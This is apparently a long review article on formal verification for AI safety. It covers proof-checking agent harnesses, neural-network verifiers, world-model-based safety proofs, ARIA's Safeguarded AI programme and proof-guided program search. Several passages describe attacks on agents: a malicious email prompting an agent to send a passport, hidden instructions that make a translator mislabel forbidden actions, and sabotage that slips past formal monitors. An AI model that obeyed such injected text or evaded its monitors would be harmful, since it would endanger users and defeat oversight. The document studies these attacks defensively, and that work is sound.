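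While the agent writes its proof, the Airlock carries out control steps, such as checking the deadline. The proof must allow for the changes that a stated number of these steps could make. No other call by the agent may run between the view and the booking, so two payments cannot rely on the same earlier total.

In the same example, the agency earns a commission from Hotel Belvedere, so its agent tries to book that hotel before anyone has rated it. The booking fails because the required statement is false and the agent can't prove it. The hotel then receives a rating of 5, and asking again returns the same rating. Later, the agent follows instructions in a malicious email and tries to send the passport to an unknown address, which fails in the same way. Both calls fail even though the Airlock detects neither the commission nor the malicious email. Once the trip is booked and the visa granted,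 the agent proves that both are done, and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, for any sequence of requests and proofs. A conventional policy has to determine by itself which calls to allow, so it can only use rules that a program can decide quickly. The Airlock only checks proofs, so a clause can be any precise statement, and no one has to design separate limits for individual payments. However, the agent can't carry out even a safe action unless it finds a proof in time. The researchers say that a future evaluation should measure how long finding proofs takes and how many requests expire.

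### When a fact is mistranslated

A proof about an action is a proof about a logical description of it. If the hotel adds a charge that the description of the booking tool rules out, the agent can exceed the budget even though its proof is valid. Rashie gives the example of an attacker who hides instructions in a document. These could make Aristotle translate a forbidden action as a permitted one, and Lean would then accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

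Rashie proposes a fixed table that links terms to Lean symbols, and would remove untrusted text before translation. During the trial period, people would compare Lean's decisions with those of human reviewers. These measures should reduce mistakes but not rule them out. Rashie also relies on Aristotle to repair its translations when Lean reports an error, but a rule that is merely too weak causes no error. The last safeguard is a sandbox around the software, but it can't stop a wrongly approved trade because the system sends that trade to the market like any other.

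A stronger reply is to keep AI models out of the translation of individual actions. The Airlock builds its statement from the same arguments it passes to the booking tool, so the agent can't describe one action and perform another. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to facts. The model proposes what to prove, but trusted software runs the tools and writes their results into the Lean file as axioms. The model can't invent a result, although a tool can still return a false one.

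Commands on a computer are harder to translate, because a one-line command can start a script that does almost anything. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records its calls to the operating system. It translates this record into actions such as "copy" and "upload" and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether makes the command's changes permanent. Otherwise, it discards the changes.

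Nobody has proved this translation correct, so Sistla and colleagues made it conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them. They also fuzzed the translation by generating chains of file transfers with known labels, carrying them out by randomly chosen methods, and comparing Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones.

The contract and the tool descriptions can still be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues say a real deployment must meet two conditions. The first, fidelity, is that the recorded state stays a valid description of the world. The second, adequacy, is that if the record satisfies the contract, any world it validly describes is safe. They propose listing every unproved assumption and who is responsible for it. They also suggest using AI models to search for unwanted outcomes that a draft contract would allow, such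 as a flight and a hotel booked for different dates. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* acknowledges that mathematics alone can't establish that a policy is the right one, and leaves this to governance.

### What blocking costs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two collections of programming tasks, containing 344 runs with attacks and 1,590 harmless ones. They used the same policy for every task, changing only which files counted as sensitive. Within its scope, Tether blocked every attack. It raised false alarms in 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. These rates are probably close to an upper limit on the share of harmless tasks that Tether would stop an agent from completing, since a blocked agent can often try another way.

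The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if all 344 attacks had been within scope, the rule of three would only imply that fewer than about 0.9% of similar attacks would be missed.

L3M tries to reduce this drawback by blocking fewer actions. It lets an agent make changes that the harness can undo and take actions whose reach a person limited in advance, such as fetching pages from an approved website. By default, a second AI model reviews any other action and may suggest a safer way to do the same work. If the two models still disagree after a limited exchange, a person decides. If nobody is there, the harness refuses the action by default, so an agent working overnight may leave some tasks unfinished.

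Tether's scores leave out two groups of runs. In the first group, the agent worked with databases or background programs that the monitor can't follow in detail. Tether can block all such contact, but that would also stop harmless database work. In the second group, the attack broke no rule about data or permissions, as when an agent deliberately puts a mistake in a program it is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues think no formal monitor could stop such attacks without also blocking useful work.

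## Can a proof cover the neural network or the agent's effects on the world?

A proof about a harness holds whatever the AI model outputs. The harness limits what an agent can do with its tools, but within those limits an error-prone or hijacked model can still write a faulty program or choose a bad hotel. Ruling out such outputs would require a proof about the neural network itself, and ruling out harm would also require a mathematical description of whatever the agent's actions affect, such as a power grid or a patient.

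### What a network verifier proves

A neural network is a function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple rule. The most common rule is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A network verifier takes a network f, a region X of inputs and a region Y of outputs, and tries to prove that

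for every x in X: f(x) is in Y.

For an image classifier, X usually contains every picture that differs only slightly from a given one, and Y contains the outputs that produce the same label. Researchers call this property local robustness. It is convenient because it can be stated without defining what a cat looks like. A person labels one picture as a cat, and the theorem extends that label to all nearly identical pictures.

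### Interval bounds on a two-neuron network

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b.

Suppose the verifier has to prove that the output y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method replaces every number with the range it could lie in and does the arithmetic on the ranges.

| Input x | Range of a | Range of b | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
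| from −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The ranges in the first row don't prove the claim, although it is true. They allow a = 1 and b = 1 together, which no input can produce, since a = 1 needs x = 1 and b = 1 needs x = −1. The ranges don't record that both neurons depend on the same x. Splitting the input at 0, as in the other two rows, solves the problem because only one neuron can be active in each half.

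The error grows with depth. Add more blocks of two neurons, each of which takes the previous output y and computes

ReLU(2y − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2y), which equals |2y − 1|.

If y is between 0 and 1, then 2y − 1 is between −1 and 1, so the new output is again between 0 and 1. The true range never grows, but the interval bound doubles with each block. From a range of 0 to u for y, the method derives upper bounds of 2u − 1 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, which add up to 2u. With ten blocks in all, the computed range for the output is 0 to 1,024.

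Splitting removes this error, but the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially. Each block has two cases, so ten blocks have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and every combination occurs for some x. With two cases each, 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and no known method is fast on all of them.

Modern verifiers avoid much of the splitting by tracking linear relations instead of plain ranges. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The same method works on every later block. In trained networks, however, linear bounds are usually too loose as well, and their errors build up from layer to layer, so verifiers still have to split some neurons.

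A person could do better by noticing that every block turns a number between 0 and 1 into another such number. This invariant proves the bound for any number of blocks by induction. Trained networks seldom have one so easy to see.

### How large a network can be

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108.

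| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice obeys ten rules over ranges of positions and speeds |
| Safety certificates for simple control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | A system that starts within safe limits stays within them |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes slightly |
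| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

The largest openly published language models have around a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), some 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. The networks in the competition are also simpler in design. Language models are transformers, and the transformers in the benchmark have only two or three layers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The transformers' designers also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. These transformers label about 60% of pictures correctly.

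Size isn't the only limit, since even the best tool, α,β-CROWN, can fail to verify small networks. Konstantin Kaulen tested it on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, using 10,000 pictures for each. After 1,000 seconds per picture, it left 2,994 of the 60,000 problems undecided. One of the better classifiers labelled 83.5% of its pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the tool could prove that the label stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a version trained to tolerate changes of 8 steps, which people would hardly notice, those figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary classifiers label well over 95% of the same kind of pictures correctly, so networks trained to be verifiable are currently much less accurate.

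Each of these theorems also covers only a single picture and images very similar to it. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover a photograph taken from another angle.

### Verdicts without proofs

Like the solvers behind Dafny, most network verifiers return a verdict without a proof, and the verdict can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955. Its developer attributes its poor performance partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false claim that a property holds only when another tool finds a counterexample.

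Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round after every step, and different processors may round differently. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The 2026 rules therefore fixed one software environment for rerunning counterexamples. This makes the scoring reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result for a case very close to the boundary can still depend on the details of the computation.

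A proof that a small program can recheck would remove the need to trust the verifier. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier can build one. The proof is a tree with a branch for each case split. The end of each branch lists a multiplier for every known equation and inequality, chosen so that the weighted sum is an obvious contradiction. In the two-neuron network, suppose that some input gives y ≥ 1.5. In the case x ≥ 0, the known facts are y = a + b, a = x, b = 0 and x ≤ 1. Adding these to y ≥ 1.5, each with multiplier 1, gives 1.5 ≤ 1. The case x ≤ 0 works the same way. The checker only has to do this arithmetic and confirm that the tree covers every case.

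These proofs are extremely large because the verifier records every intermediate bound in case it is needed. Isac and colleagues remove the bounds that the final argument never uses. Their best method shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes saving space by having the verifier prove the property for a simplified network, then prove that the simplified network allows everything the original can do.

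Another option is to verify the verification tool itself. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the part of the tool VeRAPAk that divides the input region into pieces. It proves that this part always finishes and that its structure is correct, but the proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that examine each piece.

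In both 2025 and 2026, the competition's organisers called requiring proofs a "longer term goal". For now, someone who receives a verified network generally has to rerun the verifier and trust it.

### Short proofs from understanding a network

If a person's insight can replace 1,024 cases with one invariant, understanding a trained network might also shorten proofs about it. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its answers.

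Researchers trained small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, and tried to prove a lower bound on how often each one is right. A list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, has about 17 million possibilities, so a computer can run the network on all of them and get its exact accuracy. This becomes impractical for longer lists, so the researchers looked for the mechanism the networks use. The networks attend most to the largest number and copy whatever they attend to. A proof based on this mechanism can cover a whole group of lists by showing that the network attends enough to the largest number to get the answer right, even for the least favourable list in the group.

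Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a better bound. The main obstacle was that a trained network deviates from the neat mechanism in many small ways, with no apparent pattern. On a typical input these largely cancel out, but a short proof can't track each one, so it has to allow for the case where they all add up. This loosens the bound, as in the two-neuron network, where the interval method assumed that both neurons could be at their maximum at once.

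The experiment is good evidence that understanding a network can shorten a proof about it, at least for tiny networks. It provides little evidence about whether the method would work on a language model, which has far more components and therefore far more deviations to add up. The task, finding the largest number in a list, also had an exact definition.

### Why nobody has specified a language model's good conduct

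Local robustness works for pictures because a small change in the pixels rarely changes what a picture shows. Text has no equally good measure of a small change. Removing the word "not" reverses an instruction, and a faithful paraphrase may share almost no words with the original.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark is one attempt to get around this problem. Part of it concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is human, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't. The designers generated variants of each question, with typing errors, substituted words and complete rephrasings. A language model turned every sentence into a point in a space, which the designers reduced to 30 dimensions. The region X is the smallest box that contains the points for a question and its variants. The verifier tries to prove that a small classifier labels every point in the box as a question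 about whether the chatbot is human.

The theorem covers a classifier with about 4,000 parameters but not the language model that produced the points. A rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and a sentence with another meaning may fall inside it. Even if neither happened, the theorem would show only that the system recognises the question, not that the chatbot answers it truthfully.

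The output region Y is even harder to define. Whether a reply is harmful can depend on who asked for it, what they do with it and whether it is true, and none of this appears in the text. A developer could train a second network as a judge and specify that the harm score it gives each reply must stay below a threshold. This is precise enough for a verifier, but any harmful reply that the judge scores below the threshold would satisfy the specification.

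Some rules about text are easy to define, such as "the reply never contains this password". A proof about the network adds little for these rules, because the harness can check each reply and block any that break them. Proofs about networks are most useful where blocking isn't an option. For example, a collision-avoidance system has to give the pilot some advice, because giving none could be as dangerous as advising a wrong turn.

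People also disagree about how a general-purpose assistant should behave. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, lists this among the open problems. Specifications involve choices about acceptable risks, and someone has to find out what the affected people want and combine their conflicting preferences.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part framework for reasoning about the consequences of an AI system's actions. A world model describes mathematically how those actions affect the system's surroundings. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

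Nobody can predict the world exactly, so the specification may put a limit on a probability. Ammann's example is an upper bound on the chance of harm, compared with the chance if the system did nothing.

As a small example of such a proof, suppose an AI system orders a medicine for a hospital pharmacy that starts with 20 boxes. In a deliberately crude world model, each day the stock rises by one box with probability 2/3 or falls by one with probability 1/3. The specification is that the chance of ever running out must be below one in a million.

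The proof uses the function V(s) = (1/2)ˢ, where s is the number of boxes in stock. The average value of V one day later is

2/3 × (1/2)ˢ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ˢ⁻¹ = (1/3 + 2/3) × (1/2)ˢ = V(s).

So V stays the same on average, and it is never negative. If the pharmacy runs out, s is 0 and V is 1. The chance of running out can't exceed V's starting value, or V's average would have to rise. That value is (1/2)²⁰, slightly less than one in a million, so the system meets the specification.

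Finding V takes some thought, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. For complicated systems, researchers can train a neural network, which Ammann calls a neural certificate, to serve as V. Someone then has to prove that the network satisfies the required inequality in every state, which is again the verification problem from the competition. The control systems in the competition's benchmark have two to six state variables, whereas a national power grid has many thousands.

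### Proofs from an author nobody trusts

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the most ambitious case for this approach. They argue that a proof can be trusted regardless of its author's goals, because even a system far more intelligent than humans can't prove something false. People could therefore let an AI system they don't understand recommend actions, as long as it supplied a proof that each one was safe. An action would go ahead only if a small, reliable checker accepted its proof.

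They would extend the rule to physical machines. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The attack would fail at several points if DNA synthesisers, drones and AI chips all operated only when given a valid proof that the requested job met their safety rules. Because the hardware would enforce these rules, they would also apply to stolen or freely published AI models.

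Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to prove much about language models directly, because their inner workings look "far too messy". They want AI systems to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. They expect that the powerful systems people finally deploy would generally not be neural networks. Nobody has yet extracted the abilities of a leading language model in this way, and Gross and colleagues' work on tiny transformers shows how difficult the first step is.

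The argument about untrusted authors holds for the checker, except that a clever author might exploit bugs in its kernel. The specification is the weaker point. A DNA synthesiser needs a formal rule that separates dangerous sequences from harmless ones, and biologists can't reliably predict what a new sequence will do in a human body. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with help from AI, and suggest starting with easier problems such as computer security. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. That specification is precise, but a system that meets it could still let in a thief with a stolen password.

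They also claim that if no proof of safety exists, a malicious AI system will very likely find a weakness. This seems too strong as a general rule. A system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it, particularly if the proof would require facts about the physical world that nobody knows.

### What a model of the world leaves out

The pharmacy example is flawed because its proof assumes that a factory stays open. If the factory closes and the stock is from then on as likely to fall as to rise, the pharmacy is certain to run out eventually, however many boxes it starts with. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to this case.

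Andrew Dickson, a critic of proposals like Tegmark and Omohundro's, regards this kind of gap as unavoidable. A proof applies to symbols, and people can't model living bodies, cities or economies precisely enough for a strong proof about the model to give a strong guarantee about the world. Even if they knew the laws of nature perfectly, they would also need the exact state of the world at the start, which they can't measure.

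The lack of accurate models is a more serious problem than unknown initial conditions, because a proof's invariant doesn't help if the equations themselves are wrong. Unknown initial conditions make prediction impossible in many systems, but a safety proof doesn't always need a prediction. In the small neural network, for example, each block doubles small differences, so two outputs that differ by 0.001 can end up far apart after ten more blocks. Someone who knows the input only roughly can't predict the output, but it still lies between 0 and 1, since the proof covers every starting point in that range.

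One answer is to prove the result for many models at once. Suppose the pharmacy's managers know only that the stock rises with a probability of at least 0.6 each day, and that this probability may change from day to day. The function V(s) = (2/3)ˢ then never increases on average, so the chance of running out is at most (2/3)²⁰, or about one in 3,300. The weaker assumption makes the guarantee about 300 times weaker, but it covers a wide range of supply problems, though not the closed factory, where the probability is 0.5. Someone also has to justify the 0.6 with data, so part of the evidence is statistical.

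Narrow domains make such assumptions easier to defend. Engineers have measured transformers and pumps for more than a century, and they can restrict a controller to conditions in which their equations work well. Ammann's plan also includes monitoring software that compares measurements with the model and raises an alarm when they disagree, so that a conventional backup controller can take over from the AI system. The proof has to show that the combination is safe, which may be possible even if nobody can prove anything about the AI controller alone. But the backup helps only if the alarm comes early enough and there is a safe fallback, such as shutting down a power plant. Surgery is harder to protect this way because a surgeon can't simply stop halfway through an operation.

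Chip designers' experience supports Dickson's scepticism. Engineers mostly apply formal verification to the smaller parts of a chip and test the complete design by simulating it on random inputs. They do this even though a digital circuit is about as close to pure logic as a physical object can be, and its designers have good reason to make it easy to check because a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive. In one 2023 project, proving that a circuit divides numbers correctly took seven and a half hours of computing time.

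Omohundro has replied that the tools for this work search through a circuit's states by brute force and don't use higher mathematics. The designers presumably had reasons to believe the whole chip would work, and AI systems could turn those reasons into formal proofs. A proof also needs to be found only once, and engineers can combine proofs of separate parts.

Results from 2026 support him about effort. AI agents did most of the proofs for Lee and Kang's multiprocessor, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem about xv6 covers a complete kernel on a model of a multicore computer. Neither project addresses Dickson's main point. Both assume that the physical chip behaves like the logical model, and heat, electrical noise or a manufacturing defect can make that assumption false. Decades of measurements usually make this assumption reasonable for chips, but nobody has a comparable model of how people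 will react to an AI system's advice.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple started at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has a budget of £59 million, according to its home page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has been running since mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

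ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency changed the plan. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had planned to fund a team to train specialised AI for the programme, but he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The agency cancelled that part of the programme and moved £18 million to building tools.

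The programme later dropped a second round of funding for applications in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity, although existing projects could continue. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In her May 2026 plan, she acknowledges that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on helping society withstand attacks and failures.

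The change of direction is some evidence for Dickson's view, since the programme moved from the physical world to software, where exact models exist. But ARIA says it changed direction because rapid progress in AI has made defences against cyberattacks urgent. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. As a precedent, an American military project put seL4 and other verified software into vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Attack teams with access to the real systems failed to defeat the verified parts. That result was about break-ins to the helicopter's computers and didn't depend on a model of how helicopters fly.

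The programme has produced several early tools and models, and the research lab Ink & Switch publishes a notebook about them. One tool is a modelling language based on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to represent events such as deliveries. The language adds data, chance and continuous change to the tokens, and its examples include a supply chain for industrial gas, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. Another tool, alifib, is an experimental proof assistant in which programs and proofs are diagrams. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

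None of these outputs is a physical system that AI controls under a proved guarantee. Ammann's plan also includes storage for very large collections of proofs that many AI agents could work on in parallel, and better ways for people to review specifications. In the summer of 2026, ARIA invited funding applications from teams that would build and verify security-critical components and from teams that would try to break them.

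## Can proof checking guide an automated search for better agents?

An automated search for better programs works in rounds. Each round generates variants of a program and scores them, and the next round starts from the best ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one example, AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores them. Researchers call the score a fitness signal, by analogy with natural selection.

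Chlipala argues that proof checking could supply a far better fitness signal than nature or ordinary engineering has had. Natural selection depends on whether an animal survives and reproduces, which can take a lifetime to find out, and an unfit animal may survive for years by luck. Animals can judge potential mates sooner by displays of strength or health, but a display can hide a serious flaw. Chlipala compares these displays to software testing, which samples a few situations and can miss failures in others. A proof covers every situation before the program has run, and checking it can take milliseconds. A search could therefore get through many more generations, and every survivor would meet the specification.

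Natural selection has one advantage over proof checking, because a surviving animal has coped with its real surroundings, including dangers that nobody listed in advance. A proof covers only the situations in its model and the rules in its specification.

### Searching for faster cryptography

Chlipala's main example concerns the arithmetic behind encrypted web connections, which uses numbers hundreds of bits long. Fiat Cryptography, a compiler proved correct in Rocq, generates code for this arithmetic, and all major web browsers use some of it. At first it produced programs in languages such as C, which ordinary compilers then translated into processor instructions. The result was much slower than experts' best handwritten assembly code (processor instructions in readable form). *CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the ordinary compiler with a random search.

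CryptOpt starts from an arbitrary correct translation and makes one random change, or mutation, at a time. A mutation may move an operation earlier or later, as long as it still comes after the operations it depends on and before those that depend on it. It may also replace an instruction with another that does the same job. A small example in the paper computes Z² + (Y + Z) × X + Z in 17 instructions. One mutation swaps an addition instruction for another that doesn't need a status bit cleared first. A second moves an addition up one place, so that it can use the carry from the previous addition directly instead of saving it for later. Together, these two mutations reduce the program to 11 instructions.

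CryptOpt then runs the old and new versions many times on the actual processor, in random order, and compares their median times. It keeps the new version if it is at least as fast as the old one. Each search is limited to 200,000 mutations. It tries 20 random starting points for 1,000 mutations each and uses the other 180,000 on the most promising one.

Only the final winner goes to the equivalence checker. The checker runs the original program and the assembly code on symbols instead of numbers, and records the contents of each register and memory location as an expression. It puts every expression into a standard form, for instance by sorting the terms of a sum, so that (a + b) + c and c + (b + a) become the same expression. If the outputs of both programs have the same standard forms, the programs compute the same function. Kuepper and colleagues proved in Rocq that this conclusion is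 always right, so its correctness doesn't depend on the search.

The table gives average results for five of the multiplication functions. The fourth column multiplies the checking time by 200,000.

| Multiplication for | Instructions | Time to check the winner | Time to check every mutation | Speed compared with GCC | Speed compared with Clang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly1305 (message authentication) | 73 | 0.07 s | 4 hours | 1.22× | 1.12× |
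| Curve25519 (web connections) | 173 | 0.29 s | 16 hours | 1.16× | 1.25× |
| secp256k1 (Bitcoin) | 228 | 1.78 s | 4 days | 2.62× | 1.80× |
| P-521 (a US standard) | 575 | 3.14 s | 7 days | 0.97× | 1.30× |
| SIKEp434 (a proposed defence against quantum computers) | 968 | 315 s | 2 years | 2.43× | 1.70× |

Across all 18 functions and ten types of processor, CryptOpt's code was on average 1.74 times as fast as code from the GCC compiler and 1.40 times as fast as code from Clang. The results were closer against code hand-tuned by experts. A complete Curve25519 computation took 461,000 processor cycles with CryptOpt's arithmetic and 455,000 with hand-tuned arithmetic from the OpenSSL library. For Bitcoin's curve, the computation took 527,000 cycles with CryptOpt's arithmetic and 547,000 with hand-tuned arithmetic. On two recent generations of Intel processors, CryptOpt produced the fastest known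 code for both curves, because it could adapt to the new hardware before human experts had.

CryptOpt is excellent evidence that a search can be both productive and safe, but the proof doesn't guide its search. It ranks candidates by timing short programs on a real processor, which gives fast feedback, and uses the proof only to accept or reject the winner. Every mutation is meant to preserve the program's behaviour, so the checker should reject a winner only if the search itself has a bug.

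Chlipala suggests letting a language model propose the changes, since the checker would catch its mistakes. The guarantee would be the same. However, Kuepper and colleagues designed the checker to recognise the changes that CryptOpt makes, and it rejects all code with jumps. If the model proposed a cleverer algorithm, the checker would often reject a correct program.

### Partial credit

A yes-or-no verdict gives a search no direction, because a program with one small mistake fails just as a nonsensical one does. Searches therefore need partial credit. One option is to count how many proof obligations hold. In a search for a function that returns the larger of two natural numbers, a and b, the obligations are that the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them.

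| What the candidate returns | At least a? | At least b? | Equal to a or b? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| a | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| the smaller number | no | no | yes | 1 |
| the larger number | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

The function that returns the smaller number gets the lowest score, even though reversing its comparison would correct it. The sum takes the wrong approach altogether but scores higher. A search that followed this score would discard the candidate closest to the answer.

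Proving the obligations one by one may not be enough either. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), which describes verifying more than thirty algorithms with Claude Code, stresses that the complete program must also verify under Dafny's normal settings. Its workflow uses a finer measurement, the solver's effort on each obligation, to find the parts of a proof that need restructuring.

Another option is to turn failed proofs into tests. Suppose the function should return the larger of a and b, and the first candidate always returns a. A solver finds the counterexample a = 0, b = 1, which the search keeps as a test. A candidate that returns the smaller number fails this test, so the search can reject it without running the solver. A candidate that returns the sum passes, since 0 + 1 = 1, but the solver then finds the counterexample a = 1, b = 1. Each failed proof adds a test, and the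 number of tests a candidate passes is a graded score that a computer can calculate in microseconds. Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, call this counterexample-guided synthesis.

Genetic programming, which evolves programs, has used both kinds of partial credit with some success. In 2008 Gal Katz and Doron Peled scored candidates by how far an automatic checker could confirm that they had the required properties, and evolved new algorithms that stop two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. In 2017 Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan added a solver's counterexamples to the tests and evolved small, provably correct arithmetic functions. The programs evolved in both studies are far smaller than an agent's harness.

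Larger programs are harder to reach this way. An older search tool called STOKE adds a measure of correctness to a measure of speed and tries to improve the total. It typically produces programs of up to a few dozen instructions. Kuepper and colleagues tried it on their functions, which mostly have hundreds. Writing from scratch, STOKE found no correct program in more than three days. Starting from a compiler's output, it mostly timed out, rejected the input or produced faulty code. It succeeded on one function, and its version was 73% slower than CryptOpt's. CryptOpt has an easier task because it searches only among correct programs, so it can compare each candidate with the last by speed alone.

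*Par for the Proof* (2026) applies the same division of labour to shortening Lean proofs. Its optimiser keeps an edit only if Lean still accepts the proof without placeholders, the theorem is unchanged, and a separate numerical score improves by more than a noise margin. Checking every accepted edit in Lean is practical here because each check involves one proof.

A graded score can't guide a search if all the candidates score the same. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) reports an evolutionary search for a better lower bound on the Korenblum constant, a number from complex analysis. Each candidate's score was the bound its Lean proof established. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed changes for 100 generations, starting from the published bound of 0.3554. Of 103 programs, 88 passed with exactly that value and 15 failed. The model kept resubmitting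 the original with cosmetic edits and never tried to change the structure of the proof. This was a single run in which the model had no tools, so it is weak evidence about evolutionary search in general.

### A million candidates

The case for proofs is strongest when correct programs are rare. Suppose a search produces 1,000,000 candidates, of which 100 are correct. The tests pass every correct candidate, but they also pass one wrong candidate in 1,000. About 1,000 wrong programs then survive along with the 100 correct ones, so

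1,000 / (1,000 + 100) ≈ 91%

of the survivors are wrong. If the search now picks the fastest survivor, the chance of a wrong one may be higher still, because a program can save time by leaving out work that the tests don't check.

A sound checker accepts no wrong candidates, but the search also loses every correct candidate whose proof nobody finds. Suppose an AI prover finds 30% of the proofs and each attempt costs one euro. One attempt on each of 100 correct candidates would then cost 100 euros, and the search would lose about 70 of them.

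| Filter | Correct programs kept | Wrong programs kept | Cost of proof attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| Proofs only | 30 | 0 | €1,000,000 |
| Tests, then proofs | 30 | 0 | €1,100 |

Running the tests first reduces the work by a factor of about 900 without discarding any correct programs. Failing to prove 70% of the correct programs may not matter much, because the search has to find only one. Even a prover that found 5% of the proofs would leave about five correct programs.

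However, the missing candidates are not a random sample. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fast program can be correct but too hard to prove within the budget, and that one that is easy to prove may offer little speedup. A proof filter may therefore remove the best candidates.

A second set of tests could also help. If the second set were independent, it would cut the 1,000 wrong programs that passed the first to about one. But programs that pass a good test suite tend to fail only in unusual cases, and a similar suite will probably miss many of them.

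Real filters make both kinds of error. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found mistakes in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimisation system had accepted. In another case they cite, Alive2, an automatic equivalence checker, accepted only 38.2% of the test programs from an AI system that rewrites code, although some of the rejected programs may have been wrong. Another system, which combined a limited formal check with an AI judge, had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

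The calculation also qualifies Chlipala's argument about speed. Checking a candidate is almost instant only if it comes with a proof, which someone has to find. Agents took a median of 35 minutes to update the xv6 proof. At that rate, 1,000 variants would take 24 days one after another, and a faster checker would hardly change this. Fast checking mainly helps a buyer who chooses among finished agents from many sellers, since each seller has already produced the proof.

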